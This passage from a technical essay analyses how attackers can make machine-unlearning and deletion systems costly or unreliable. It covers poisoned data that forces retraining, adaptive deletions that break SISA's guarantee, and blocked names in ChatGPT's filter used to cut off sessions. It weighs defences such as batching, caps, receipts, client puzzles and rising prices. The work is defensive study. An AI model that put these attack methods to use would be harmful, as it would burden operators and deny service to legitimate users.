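The operator could instead wait until deletions had hit all three copies, which would take about 367 deletions on average. In Tavory and colleagues' model, where one rebuild restores every copy, this would reduce rebuilds to about 27 per 10,000 deletions. But it would leave no valid copy to serve users during the rebuild.

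Tavory and colleagues assume one copy, so the extra rebuilds also reduce the savings they report. On a dataset of 1.4 million online comments, QSS was 483 times as fast per deletion as SISA with five shards, and on sentences from film reviews it was four times as fast. With three copies and a rebuild after every hit, these figures would fall to about 160 times and 1.2 times. The timings are for a version that removes only an example's label, such as "positive review", and keeps the text. Removing the whole example lowered accuracy by a median of about five percentage points compared with that version.

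### What secrecy saves and what it doesn't

In the earlier invented example, a rebuild costs $50,000, a request costs its sender $5, and review costs the operator $20. An attacker who knew the random fractions could achieve a cost ratio of about 10,000. With three copies, an attacker who didn't know them would cause an average of $746 in rebuilding per request, a ratio of about 150.

Secrecy therefore removes most of the attacker's advantage, but a large number of requests can still be expensive for the operator. Ten thousand requests would cost the attacker $50,000 and the operator about $7.7 million. The attacker would also need the right to delete 10,000 examples, which might require many Sybil accounts.

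How much secrecy helps depends on how rarely requests trigger extra work and how much work each one triggers. A random string seldom collides in a hash table, and each collision adds only one comparison. In QSS, deletions that trigger extra work are also rare, but each one forces a rebuild. In SISA, every deletion requires some retraining, which is why hiding the shard assignments helped little.

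Many deletions arriving together are a particular danger, because they may hit every copy before the operator can rebuild any of them. If a batch contains B deletions and there are p copies, the chance of this is

(1 − (1 − ρ)^B)^p.

The table applies this formula to three copies with ρ at 0.5%. The middle column uses 1 − (1 − ρ)^(3B), the chance that the batch hits at least one copy.

| Deletions in the batch | Chance of hitting at least one copy | Chance of hitting all three |
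|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 49 | 52% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 95% | 25% |
| 1,300 | Almost 100% | 99.6% |

Tavory and colleagues state that a batch needs more than 1,300 deletions before the chance of losing all three copies exceeds 1%, but the formula printed beside that figure gives 49. At 1,300 deletions, losing all three is almost certain. At $5 per request, an attacker could reach the 1% level for $245 instead of $6,500, so an operator who relied on the published figure would greatly underestimate the risk.

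The same danger exists if requests arrive separately during a rebuild. The chance of losing the two remaining copies is about 0.24% with ten deletions in that time, 40% with 200, and 99% with 1,000.

### Can an attacker find the secret fraction?

An attacker might learn from a slow response that a deletion had forced a rebuild, but the example would already be gone and couldn't be deleted again, whereas a string known to collide can be reused. If the operator draws a new random fraction for each rebuild, anything the attacker learned about the old fraction also becomes useless against the rebuilt copy.

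A test that identified members of the secret fraction before deletion would be more dangerous. QSS trains its base model only on that fraction, which held as few as 256 examples in the experiments, and neural networks are often unusually confident about examples they trained on. If the model made unusually confident predictions on some of an attacker's own examples, those examples might be in the fraction.

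Tavory and colleagues ran a privacy test on photographs of faces. It scored about 0.52, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. They tested whether one could tell that a photograph was anywhere in the training data, not whether it was in the secret fraction, so how well QSS hides that fraction is still untested.

If the examples that take work to delete are chosen at random, an attacker also can't make an example more likely to be chosen by changing its content. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) instead presents a method that trains on a small "core set" of the data, selected according to what the examples contain. Deleting anything outside the core set takes no work. In a support vector machine, a model that separates two categories with the widest possible gap, the core set consists of the examples that determine the boundary. An attacker who contributed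 examples close to the boundary might get many of them into the core set.

Lu and colleagues also rely on a weaker definition of unlearning. It protects deleted data from someone who sees everything the system still stores, but it does not require the result to match retraining on all the remaining data.

### When published predictions reveal the randomness

Leaked randomness can also break the guarantee that a deletion is complete, even if the deletion takes no longer. SISA's guarantee assumes that people choose what to delete without looking at the system's predictions. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* gives a simple example of the guarantee failing when they do look.

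Suppose the training data contains every example twice, and the operator divides it at random among three shards. Each shard's model memorises its own examples and learns nothing else. The majority vote is correct on an example if its two copies are in different shards, because two of the three models have then memorised it. This happens for about two thirds of the examples.

An attacker now asks to delete every example that the system gets right. In every remaining pair, both copies are in the same shard, so the system gets all of them wrong. If the operator had retrained from scratch, a new random division would have split about two thirds of these pairs across different shards. SISA's result therefore differs greatly from what retraining would produce, even though the operator followed the deletion procedure correctly.

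The researchers also tested real neural networks, with two or six shards, on small photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They published each shard's model and guessed that each example belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it. They then deleted the examples they guessed were in half of the shards. Afterwards, the models for those shards tended to be less accurate than the others. Retraining with a new random division would have removed this pattern.

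In ordinary SISA, these attacks do not increase the computation needed for a deletion, because each example is in one shard and one request still leads to the retraining of one model. In the variant that the researchers analysed, an example can be in several shards, and an attacker could look for examples that are in many. With 50,000 examples, their bounds imply that, with 99% probability, a deletion affects at most four shards if requests do not depend on the models, and at most six if they do. The operator would need more computation if it discovered that the guarantee had failed and decided to retrain everything.

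### Differential privacy as a repair

Differential privacy adds noise to published results so that they depend very little on any one hidden input. It usually protects people's records, but *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* uses it to protect the random choices behind each shard. Changing one shard's choices can raise the probability of any set of published predictions to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. The predictions then reveal too little about the shards for an attacker to choose deletions that break the guarantee.

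But every published prediction reveals a little, and the total eventually reaches the limit. The operator must then retrain all the models with new random choices. If each prediction uses a privacy allowance of ε₀, retraining is due once the number of predictions exceeds about

ε²/(8ε₀² ln(1/δ)).

With ε = 0.5, ε₀ = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the limit is about 2,260 predictions. The repair protects the deletion guarantee but creates a new attack, because anyone who can use the model could bring forward a full retraining just by asking it questions. Ordinary use of a popular service would reach the limit almost at once.

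The researchers acknowledge that their theorem would not give useful limits in most realistic settings. In their experiments, however, adding much less noise during training than the theorem requires stopped their attack and reduced accuracy only modestly.

QSS might have the same weakness as SISA, because it also makes its random choices before any deletion requests arrive. Tavory and colleagues prove that subtraction matches a rebuild that uses the same random fraction. They do not show that it matches a rebuild with a new fraction when an attacker chooses the deletions after studying the model.

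Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, argue that matching retraining is the wrong goal when deletion requests depend on published models. For example, suppose a database holds −2, 2 and either −1 or 1, and the published "model" is their sum. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number requests deletion; otherwise everyone with a positive number does. This leaves 2 if the third number was −1, and −2 if it was 1. Someone who knows how people react can therefore work out the third number from the new sum, even though the operator has deleted it correctly.

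They conclude that a model must also limit what it reveals about the people whose data remains. They also warn that the partial results some systems store to speed up later deletions can leak deleted data over a series of releases. Both are privacy problems and do not in themselves increase the operator's computation.

### Algorithms with a guaranteed running time

An algorithm that is fast on every input does not need secret randomness to protect it. Programmers can replace a hash table with a balanced tree, which finds an item by going left or right after each comparison. In a simple tree, items that arrive in sorted order form one long branch, so storing n of them takes about n²/2 comparisons. A red-black tree, one of the structures that Crosby and Wallach recommend, rearranges itself to keep its branches short. With 10,000 items, no search takes more than about 27 comparisons.

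Storing 10,000 items in a red-black tree therefore takes at most about 270,000 comparisons, whatever the attacker sends. A hash table takes 50 million under attack, but only 5,000 when working normally. Programmers also tend to regard hash tables as simpler and faster, according to Aumasson and Bernstein, which helps to explain why hash tables remain so common.

An operator who writes output filters as regular expressions could adopt Thompson's method, but would have to give up the advanced features it can't handle. This would prevent a Cloudflare-style failure in the filters, though it wouldn't protect the model's weights.

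### Deletion by a fixed calculation

Ridge regression, a form of least-squares regression that penalises large weights, is the closest unlearning equivalent of a balanced tree. With one input x, one output y and a penalty λ, the best weight is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ).

Suppose the examples (x, y) are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), and λ is 1. Then w = 29/15, or about 1.93. To delete (3, 7), the operator subtracts 21 from the top and 9 from the bottom, which gives 8/6, or about 1.33. Training on the other two examples would give exactly the same answer.

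With many inputs, the two sums become tables of numbers, but deleting an example still means subtracting its contribution and updating the solution. The number of operations grows with the square of the number of inputs and does not depend on the number or content of the examples. With 384 inputs, each deletion takes roughly 150,000 operations, so an ordinary processor would complete 10,000 deletions in about a second.

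Poisoned data can't slow this calculation down, and no deletion triggers a rebuild. In the invented example, the $20 review would then be almost the operator's only expense, making the cost ratio about 4. An attacker would gain more by making requests hard to judge than by choosing particular data.

Ridge regression can only add up weighted inputs, so it works well only if the inputs are already informative. Tavory and colleagues took their inputs from a frozen language network. Ridge regression was 89.5% accurate at sorting news stories into four topics, compared with 89.9% for the label-deletion version of QSS. On the film-review sentences, the figures were 83.7% and 85.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

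The guarantee does not cover the frozen network. If the nurse's address was in the text used to train that network, subtracting her examples from the final layer would not remove the address's influence on the network. An operator could use this method for a classifier that sorts requests or screens answers, as long as nobody needed to delete the data used to train the frozen network.

Extending QSS to a whole chatbot looks difficult. The label-deletion version of QSS was 15.6 percentage points less accurate than SISA on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and a language model typically chooses each token from tens of thousands of possibilities or more.

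### When a fixed number of steps is not enough

Most models have no formula for deletion, so many methods adjust the weights in small steps. An operator can guarantee the running time by always stopping after the same number of steps, but may then stop before the deletion is complete.

Suppose each step halves the distance between the current weights and the weights that retraining would give. If that distance starts at D, then after T steps it is

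D/2^T.

Deleting an ordinary example might start with D = 1, so ten steps would reduce the distance to about 0.001. If a poisoned example started with D = 100, ten steps would leave about 0.1, and reaching 0.001 would take 17 steps. The operator must either allow the extra steps, which gives the attacker some control over the running time, or accept a less complete deletion.

Certified removal has a variable running time because the operator retrains the model when the error bound grows too large. A method with a fixed number of steps must instead show that a deleted example's remaining influence is acceptably small for every example the system might accept. Otherwise, an attacker who can't increase the operator's computation could still make the operator break its promise to delete data.

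Stopping early is safer in some software than in unlearning. Bernstein's DNS cache stops searching after 100 entries in the same bucket and treats the item as missing. The program can look the address up again, so a wrong answer does little harm. If an unlearning program stops too early, part of a person's data may continue to influence the model after the operator has told them the data is gone.

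Adding noise to the weights can hide the remaining influence of deleted records. Chourasia and Shah propose training with noise that limits what the model reveals about any current record, and show that the same noise quickly erases information about deleted ones. But stronger protection reduces accuracy. For convex models, their bound on the extra training loss doubles each time the operator halves the privacy limit for current records.

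## Batching, limits and checks on what a request may contain

Programmers can limit an algorithm's input instead of changing the algorithm. The Apache web server accepts at most 100 header fields by default, which limits a quadratic-time task to around 10,000 steps. With 100,000 fields, the same task would take about ten billion steps. Ordinary browsers send far fewer than 100 fields, so the cap does not inconvenience honest users.

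### Limits that drop requests

Capping the size of a table may not be enough, because a small table can still take a lot of work to search. Crosby and Wallach cite a case in which 400 packets a second overloaded a Linux server with four processors, even though the table under attack had a size limit. Similarly, several early patches for KeyTrap failed because each counted only some of the resolver's work.

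A timeout limits the work directly by stopping any task that runs too long. It suits lookups because the program can safely stop a lookup and retry it, as the DNS cache described earlier does.

An operator can't use a timeout to drop a valid deletion request, because the person is still entitled to the deletion. The operator can only handle the request another way, such as in the next full retraining. An attacker who made the quick update time out would therefore cause the full retraining that the timeout was meant to prevent.

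User feedback is easier to limit because an operator has no duty to train on users' votes. A cap of ten votes per user in each training round would exclude 190 of the 200 hostile upvotes in the earlier example, and nobody would have to process them later. An operator can also cap the length of a deletion request, say at 100 web addresses per form, although someone whose data appears on 300 pages would then need three forms. These caps make it harder to meet Crosby and Wallach's condition that enough hostile input must get through, but the attacker can still know the rule and choose the input.

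### Handling deletion requests in batches

Batching is the nearest equivalent of a cap for deletion requests. The certified removal program already accepts a set of examples in one call and retrains at most once per call.

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 requests for poisoned data, and the operator handles them one at a time. At the retrain interval of 8.15 that Marchant and colleagues measured, each cycle consists of 8.15 quick updates and one retraining, so the number of retrainings is

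1,000 / (8.15 + 1) ≈ 109.

Processing 1,000 requests in one batch requires one retraining instead of about 109. At the hypothetical price of $50,000 per retraining used earlier, this cuts the total from about $5.5 million to $50,000, and the cost ratio from about 1,100 to 14. The figure of 109 is extrapolated from a short test, and the rate in the longer test described earlier would give 77.

Batching can also make the first retraining easier to trigger. The error bound β grows with the square of the update's length. If m deletions each push the weights the same distance in the same direction, handling them together adds m² units to β, compared with m units if they are handled separately. Three or four crafted images might then be enough to pass the threshold, instead of eight or nine. Ordinary examples push in different directions and partly cancel, so batching affects them less. Marchant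 and colleagues designed their images for deletion in a single call but deleted them one by one.

An attacker who understands the schedule would therefore send just enough requests to spoil each batch. Ten requests cost $50 and cause $50,200 of retraining and review, a ratio of about 1,000. Batching limits the total cost, but it does little to reduce the ratio for the first few requests. The table shows the maximum yearly cost of retraining, however many requests arrive.

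| Time between batches | Most retrainings in a year | Highest yearly retraining cost | Average wait for the next batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 365 | $18.25 million | Half a day |
| One week | 52 | $2.6 million | 3.5 days |
| Four weeks | 13 | $650,000 | 14 days |

An operator who already retrains on a fixed schedule pays this amount even without an attack, so a hostile request adds only the cost of reviewing it. The disadvantage is delay, because a four-week gap between retraining runs leaves little time for review and testing within the usual one-month limit.

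Batching doesn't suit every system. With QSS, a large batch may hit every copy of the model at once, as calculated earlier.

### Interim filters and the names ChatGPT would not produce

While a request waits for its batch, the operator can rely on an output filter. The number of filter rules in force is the number added each day times the average number of days each one stays. If 100 valid requests arrive daily and each waits 20 days for retraining, testing and release, about 2,000 rules are in force. If each rule wrongly blocked one answer in a million, together they would wrongly block about one in 500.

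A badly designed filter can do much more harm. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that typing the name anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation, produced an error and ended the chat. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

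Some of these people had complained about ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue after it falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to have his data deleted, and Techdirt infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, but he told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Zittrain, another law professor, had made no known complaint. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, according to ZME Science.

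Anyone could exploit these blocks. TechSpot describes a demonstration in which a blocked name, written almost illegibly in an image, interrupted a user's session. It adds that a website owner could include such a name on a page to prevent ChatGPT from processing it. The attacker wouldn't need to send OpenAI a request, because the block was already in place after somebody else's complaint. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes related attacks that use false alarms in safety filters to deny service to legitimate users.

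Temporary filters can also stay in place for a long time. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found the other names still blocked. A reader had told Techdirt about the block on Hood's name roughly 18 months earlier. The campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported in April that ChatGPT still refused to answer questions about Turley.

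A narrower rule would be harder to abuse. For the nurse in the earlier example, the filter could look for her name and address together in the model's answer and remove only that passage. Her name in an image would not trigger it, and other people with the same name could still use the chatbot. This rule would take more work to write and test than a block on a name, and the operator would still have to delete it once the corrected model was in use.

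### Limits per requester

An operator might also limit the total number of deletion requests it accepts each day, but an attacker could use up the allowance. If the limit were 100 and an attacker sent 500 requests alongside 80 honest ones, a random selection would include only about 14 of the honest requests. Limiting each requester separately avoids this if the operator can tell requesters apart.

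The number of requests is a poor measure of their effect, however, because in certified removal one deletion can use up far more of the error allowance than another. The closest design for sharing out such an allowance comes from online advertising. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a proposed web standard that lets advertisers measure whether people who saw an advertisement later bought something. Each browser keeps a privacy budget, which limits how much all websites together may learn about its user in a given period. Once the budget runs out, the browser returns empty reports, so a hostile website could use up the budget and disable measurement for everyone else.

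Limiting each website's share of the budget does not stop an attacker from exhausting it, because one attacker can register many domain names. In one of Tholoniat and colleagues' examples, the total budget is 4 and each website may use 0.5, so eight domains are enough to exhaust it. They also reject a limit on use over short periods, because an attacker could use the budget slowly enough to stay below the limit, and lengthening the period would let attackers target the limit itself.

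A similar cap could apply to β in certified removal, although nobody appears to have tested one. On the earlier figures for handwritten 3s and 8s, an ordinary deletion uses about 0.8% of the allowance and a poisoned one about 12%. If each account were limited to 2%, and any deletion that would exceed this waited for the next scheduled retraining, an attacker would need 50 accounts to exhaust the allowance, instead of about nine requests from one account. At $5 per request, forcing an extra retraining would cost $250 instead of $45, and the cost ratio would fall from about 1,100 to about 200.

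A tighter cap would not help much more, since about 132 ordinary requests use up the allowance anyway. It would also delay more honest people whose data is unusual. The calculation assumes that extra accounts are free, in which case an attacker can use Sybil accounts to defeat the cap and pay only for 50 requests. If each account costs $100, the attacker pays $5,250 and the ratio falls to about 10, so most of the protection comes from the difficulty of opening accounts.

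Tholoniat and colleagues solve the problem by tying new allowances to real clicks, which a browser can recognise and which are hard to fake. Each click can open new allowances for only two or three websites. The damage an attacker can do therefore depends on how many real people visit the attacker's sites and what they do there, regardless of how many domains the attacker owns. The draft standard has adopted the design.

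An AI operator sees accounts and forms instead of clicks, so it would need to base its limits on another scarce resource, such as a verified identity or a long history of contributions. Like simple caps, these limits restrict how much hostile input gets through. How well they work depends on how well the operator can prevent one person from posing as many people.

### Proof that an item was in the training data

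Another group of defences restricts what a request may contain. The operator can require proof that the item to be unlearned was in the training data, which would stop attacks that ask a system to unlearn something it never learned. Jasiorski and colleagues mention hash-checking as one way to do this. Before training, the operator stores a short code, or hash, calculated from each item, to check requests against. With 32-byte cryptographic hashes, the records for a billion items would take up 32 gigabytes.

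But an exact hash rejects slightly different copies, and the six more tolerant checks described earlier let malicious images through. A receipt avoids both problems. When a user uploads a photograph, the service gives it a number, which the user quotes in any later deletion request. The operator then unlearns its own stored copy, which the requester cannot alter.

Receipts only partly prevent an attacker from supplying the input. An attacker can no longer invent material at the time of the request, but can still contribute poisoned data before training and hold a genuine receipt for it, as in the slow-down attack. The attacker can also choose a harmful combination of genuine items.

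The operator could try to reject poisoned data before training. Marchant and colleagues point out that small changes to ordinary examples are hard to detect. Excluding every example with a large influence would also remove some legitimate data.

Receipts are of no use to the nurse. She never uploaded her address, and she can't know which web pages the developer collected.

### Letting the operator choose the forget set

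When someone wants their private information removed from a model, the operator can accept only a name and work out for itself what the model should forget. *From Anchors to Supervision* proposes a method for this called MAGE. It prevents hidden triggers and spares people from uploading another copy of the information they want removed.

MAGE starts by asking the model about the named person ten times. It lists the people, places and works that appear in the answers and gives each one a score:

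s(v) = (number of answers that mention v) / 10.

In the tests on public figures, the program kept every item that scored at least 0.2. It then queried the model about the person in connection with each item to map what the model associates with the name. The program uses the strongest links to generate questions and answers for the model to forget. It also generates questions about related people, which some unlearning methods can use to protect knowledge the model should keep.

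The researchers compared MAGE with other ways of writing a forget set, using eight public figures and a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights. The table shows how much of the correct wording appeared in the model's answers, so lower is better for the target and higher is better for related people.

| Source of the forget set | Gradient ascent: target | Gradient ascent: related people | Preference optimisation: target | Preference optimisation: related people |
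|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia-based questions (ELUDe) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Model's own questions (DirectQA) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MAGE | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

MAGE removed slightly more information about the target than the questions based on Wikipedia did, without using any outside text. But stronger forgetting also did more damage. With preference optimisation, the score for related people fell by about 40%, so an update can be unsafe even when the attacker does not control the forget set.

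Forget sets whose generated questions contained no correct facts worked about as well as those with only correct ones. This may be because the model itself produced the false facts, so they were familiar to it. Gradient ascent does more damage when it targets unfamiliar text, as described earlier.

The method is less suited to private people. Suppose the model reveals the nurse's address in 1% of its answers. To reach a score of 0.2, the address must appear in at least two of the first ten, and the chance of that is

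1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4%.

MAGE would almost certainly miss the one fact the nurse wants removed. Even in tests with invented authors, whom the model had been trained heavily on, MAGE failed to recover some details, such as their gender. The nurse could improve her chances by specifying that the request concerns her home address, and this would still leave her little room to insert hostile text.

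MAGE largely removes the attacker's control over the input, but the attacker still picks the name, and famous names take more queries to process. Public figures took an average of 88.36 rounds of questions, compared with 13.75 for invented authors. At up to ten queries per round, that is up to about 880 queries for a public figure and 140 for an invented author. Famous names probably also have more connections that an update could damage. The operator can cap the number of rounds, and requiring proof of identity would stop most people from requesting the deletion of information about a celebrity.

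### Testing, staged release and rollback

If a harmful request passes all these checks, the operator can still catch the damage through testing before most users see it. Testing each request separately is expensive. At the earlier invented price of $500 for a full test, it would give a cost ratio of 100 for a $5 request, before counting any other work. One test for a batch of 1,000 requests would cost 50 cents per request.

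However, large batches make a harmful request harder to find. Suppose one request in a batch of 1,000 damages a model during gradient ascent. The operator can restore the old weights, unlearn half of the batch, test the result, and repeat with whichever half contains the harmful request. This takes up to ten tests and about 1,000 trial deletions. At $20 per deletion, the search costs about $25,000 including tests, and repeating the 999 valid deletions and testing the result costs about $20,500 more. For a batch of 40, the whole procedure costs about $5,100. Large batches therefore suit full retraining, where the fixed cost is high and crafted wording has no effect, while smaller batches are safer for quick updates that a request can corrupt.

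In a staged release, a small share of users receives the new model first. This limits the harm from faults that the tests missed, and Cloudflare could have used it for the firewall rule that caused its outage. But a rare fault may take a long time to appear in a small group. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and gives the new model to 1% of users. If the fault appears in one conversation in 5,000, there is a 95% chance of it appearing at least once in about 15,000 conversations, which take a day and a half. If only one affected user in 100 reports it, the service must wait about 150 days for a 95% chance of receiving a report.

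The trial also delays deletions for the people who requested them. While it runs, 99% of users still have the old model, so the interim filters must stay in place. The operator must also run two versions at once.

Attackers might target the trial by sending false complaints to make the operator withdraw a good update. If 100 complaints trigger a withdrawal and the operator randomly assigns 1% of accounts to the trial, an attacker would need about 10,000 accounts to have 100 in the trial. Random assignment protects trials much better than shards, because the attacker needs many accounts in one small group instead of one item in every shard.

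Rollback requires the operator to keep old copies of the weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing thirty copies would cost about $1,200 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte, which is trivial compared with the cost of retraining. But the old copies still contain whatever the operator has since deleted, and keeping them indefinitely would defeat the purpose of deleting the data. An operator can therefore keep each copy for only a limited time, and must restore the interim filters whenever it rolls back to one.

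Rollback also offers no lasting remedy when the damage comes from a valid request, because the operator must still delete the data and can then only try to repair the model. Jasiorski and colleagues propose "healing", in which the operator keeps some examples out of the original training and later trains on the one most similar to each deleted item. A more thorough version keeps a "twin" in reserve for every important example, which doubles the data needed for that part of the training set. They found that the benefit varied with the model and other conditions. They also acknowledge that the more closely the replacement resembles the deleted item, the more of that item's properties return to the model. This may be harmless for a photograph of a cat, but the closest match to a web page with the nurse's address could be another page with the same address.

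## Charging for requests and refusing abusive ones

Caps, receipts and tests limit the harm a hostile request can do. An operator could also make each request take more computation to send. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested this in 1992 to combat junk email. The sender's computer would have to solve a small puzzle before sending each message. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice, but anyone sending a million messages would need a great deal of computing power.

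### Client puzzles

Programmers now call this kind of task a client puzzle. In a common version, the server sends the client a random string and a number k. The client must find a second string such that the hash of the two together begins with k zero bits. With a good hash function there is no shortcut, so the client has to try about 2ᵏ strings on average. The server checks the answer by computing a single hash. When k is 20, the client does about a million times as much work as the server. The server can raise k during an attack and drop the puzzle afterwards.

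Crosby and Wallach doubted that puzzles were a good answer to algorithmic complexity attacks. Other researchers had proposed them for servers that set up encrypted connections, which attackers could overload by making them perform many decryptions. Crosby and Wallach accepted that use because decryption takes a lot of work even when programmed well. They thought a puzzle "out of place" when a task is slow only because of a poor algorithm, as when a browser took far too long to lay out nested tables on a web page. The programmer can fix the algorithm, and a puzzle would make honest users do extra work because of the programmer's mistake.

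The work of retraining is avoidable for some models but not for others. A company that retrained a ridge regression model for every deletion would be using a poor algorithm, since subtracting the deleted data's contribution gives the same result. For a large language model, nobody has found a way to get the exact result with less computation than retraining, so the heavy computation is unavoidable with today's methods. Certified removal falls in between, because the operator's settings strongly affect how often the model is retrained. Reviewing a disputed request is also inherently labor-intensive, since someone has to weigh the evidence.

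Even for inherently expensive work, a puzzle that matched the operator's cost would take honest people too long to solve. If an hour on one processor core costs five cents, a puzzle to match the $20 review in the earlier example would take 400 core-hours, or 50 hours on an eight-core laptop. A puzzle to match a $50,000 retraining would take the same laptop about 14 years. A puzzle that took one core a minute would be tolerable, but it would add less than a tenth of a cent to the $5 an attacker already spends on writing a request. Puzzles are therefore more useful against automated floods of very cheap requests, such as votes from fake accounts, than against carefully written ones.

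### A price that rises with demand

With a fixed fee, the operator's costs grow in proportion to the attacker's spending. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues, 2022) presents a pricing scheme that makes them grow more slowly. The server charges the cost of handling one request for the first request, twice that for the second, three times that for the third, and so on. The fee can be money, computation or any other resource. A program called an estimator keeps a rough count of honest requests, and the price returns to its starting level each time that count goes up by one.

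Suppose an attacker sends 141 false requests before each honest one. The attacker pays

1 + 2 + … + 141 = 141 × 142/2 = 10,011.

The next honest user pays 142, and the server spends 142 handling all the requests. Together they spend 284, less than 3% of what the attacker spends. Over 100 honest requests, the attacker spends about 1,000,000, while the server and honest users spend a total of 28,400.

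More generally, let B be the attacker's total spending and g the number of honest requests. If the attacker sends b false requests before each honest one, B is about gb²/2, while the other side spends about 2g(b + 1). Eliminating b gives a cost to the defenders of about

2√(2Bg) + 2g.

An attacker who spends four times as much therefore only about doubles the defenders' cost. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that when the estimator is reasonably accurate, this cost is

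O(√(B(g + 1)) + g + 1)

however the attacker times the requests. The O means that the cost grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. With B = 1,000,000 and g = 100, the root is about 10,000 and the remaining terms add 101. The example's 28,400 is higher because it includes the constants. They also proved that no other pricing rule in their model can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with secret random choices.

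Raising the price more steeply would work less well. In a simulated attack with B = 10,000, charging each request the square of its position cost the defenders about 3.3 times as much as the simple rule, because the honest person last in line paid so much. A flat price cost them about 33 times as much as the simple rule.

The estimator does not have to tell honest requests from false ones. If an operator normally receives 80 honest requests a day, the estimator can add one to its count every 18 minutes, so an attacker cannot fool it by making false requests look genuine. Errors in the count still raise the defenders' cost. In a simulation with B = 10,000,000, the cost relative to the attacker's spending rose by half when the count could be off by a factor of about 2, and was 15.5 times as high when it could be off by a factor of about 32.

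This kind of estimator would overcharge people during a surge of legitimate requests. Suppose a chatbot leaks personal data and 800 people a day ask for deletion instead of 80. Ten people would arrive in each 18-minute period and pay between 1 and 10 units, or 5.5 on average. If each unit represents a $20 review, the victims of the leak would pay an average of $110 each.

In the worked example, honest people's fees also made up half of the defenders' cost of 28,400 units. Each person paid 142 units, or $2,840 at the same price. Chakraborty and colleagues include these fees in the cost the algorithm tries to keep low, but even when the total is small, the fees can be ruinous for the people who pay them.

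### Why a filter alone does not change the growth

A filter that blocks most false requests reduces the operator's cost by a fixed factor. If each false request costs the attacker 1, a filter that stops 99.9% of them lets through 1,000 out of a million and 2,000 out of two million. The operator's cost still rises in proportion to B, so Chakraborty and colleagues argue that filtering alone cannot give the defender a lasting advantage as attacks grow.

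But that advantage may appear only in very large attacks. With g = 100 and B = 1,000,000, the 99.9% filter leaves the operator handling 1,000 false requests, far less work than the 28,400 units under the rising price. By the formula above, pricing would take less work than the filter only once the attacker had spent about 800 million units. If the filter let through 5% of false requests, it would admit 50,000 of them, and pricing would take less work once the attacker had spent about 320,000 units. These figures leave out the work of running the filter and the honest requests it blocks. Chakraborty and colleagues cite an accuracy of around 95% for such filters, and note that an operator can combine a filter with pricing.

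### When requests cost different amounts

The theorem assumes that every request costs the server 1 unit to handle. That is roughly true of simple web requests but not of model corrections. In the earlier invented example, a retraining costs $50,000, 2,500 times as much as a $20 review. If each of the 14,100 false requests in the worked example forced a retraining, the operator would spend about 35 million units, 35 times as much as the attacker. Marchant and colleagues' poisoned data forced a retraining about once in nine requests. At that rate, the operator would still spend about four times as much as the attacker.

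The operator's cost would still grow only with the square root of B, but from a much higher starting point. If handling a false request costs w units, the two sides spend equal amounts when w√(2Bg) = B, ignoring the fees that honest people pay. This gives

B = 2gw².

With g = 100 and w = 2,500, the attacker would have to spend 1.25 billion units, or $25 billion, before the operator came out ahead.

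The operator could instead base the price on the work each request will cause. In SISA, this depends on the item's shard and slice, which the operator can look up. In certified removal, the operator can tell from the quick update, before any retraining starts, how much of the error allowance a deletion uses. But these prices would be unfair to honest people. With ten slices per shard, someone whose photograph happened to be in the first slice would pay more than five times as much as someone whose photograph was in the last. The operator also couldn't price a review this way, because nobody knows how long a disputed request will take until a reviewer has looked at it.

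### Legal duties and deadlines

The law forbids charging for many of these requests. The table lists five sets of rules that an AI operator might face.

| Rules | Who must act | Time allowed | Protection against abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 12 (EU) | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | One month, plus two more for complex or numerous requests | Fee or refusal if requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive" |
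| Digital Services Act, Articles 16 and 23 (EU) | Online platforms | "Timely", with no fixed number of days | Suspension of people who often send manifestly unfounded notices |
| Copyright Act, section 512 (US) | Hosts and search engines that want protection from damages | "Expeditiously" | Damages for knowingly false claims |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Platforms that mainly carry users' content | 48 hours | No penalty for false requests |
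| Code of practice for general-purpose AI, copyright chapter (EU) | Developers that have signed it | A reasonable time | No duty to act on manifestly unfounded complaints or repeats already answered |

Of the five, the GDPR and the code of practice apply most clearly to the developer of a chatbot. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation with a model hardly fits that definition. The US copyright rules cover material that users store on a service, as well as links to material elsewhere, but it is unsettled whether they extend to text that a model generates. A company that runs both a chatbot and a social network could be subject to all five.

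If decisions have a fixed deadline, an attacker only has to delay them past it. In the earlier queue, a team judged 100 cases a day in order of arrival. Making the next honest person wait a month would take about 3,000 requests sent at once, costing $15,000 at $5 each. Under a 48-hour deadline, 200 requests costing $1,000 would be enough to make the next decision late. A steady load can also cause missed deadlines. With 99 arrivals a day, the average decision takes one day, but about 14% take more than two (e⁻² ≈ 0.135).

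### Fees and refusals under the GDPR

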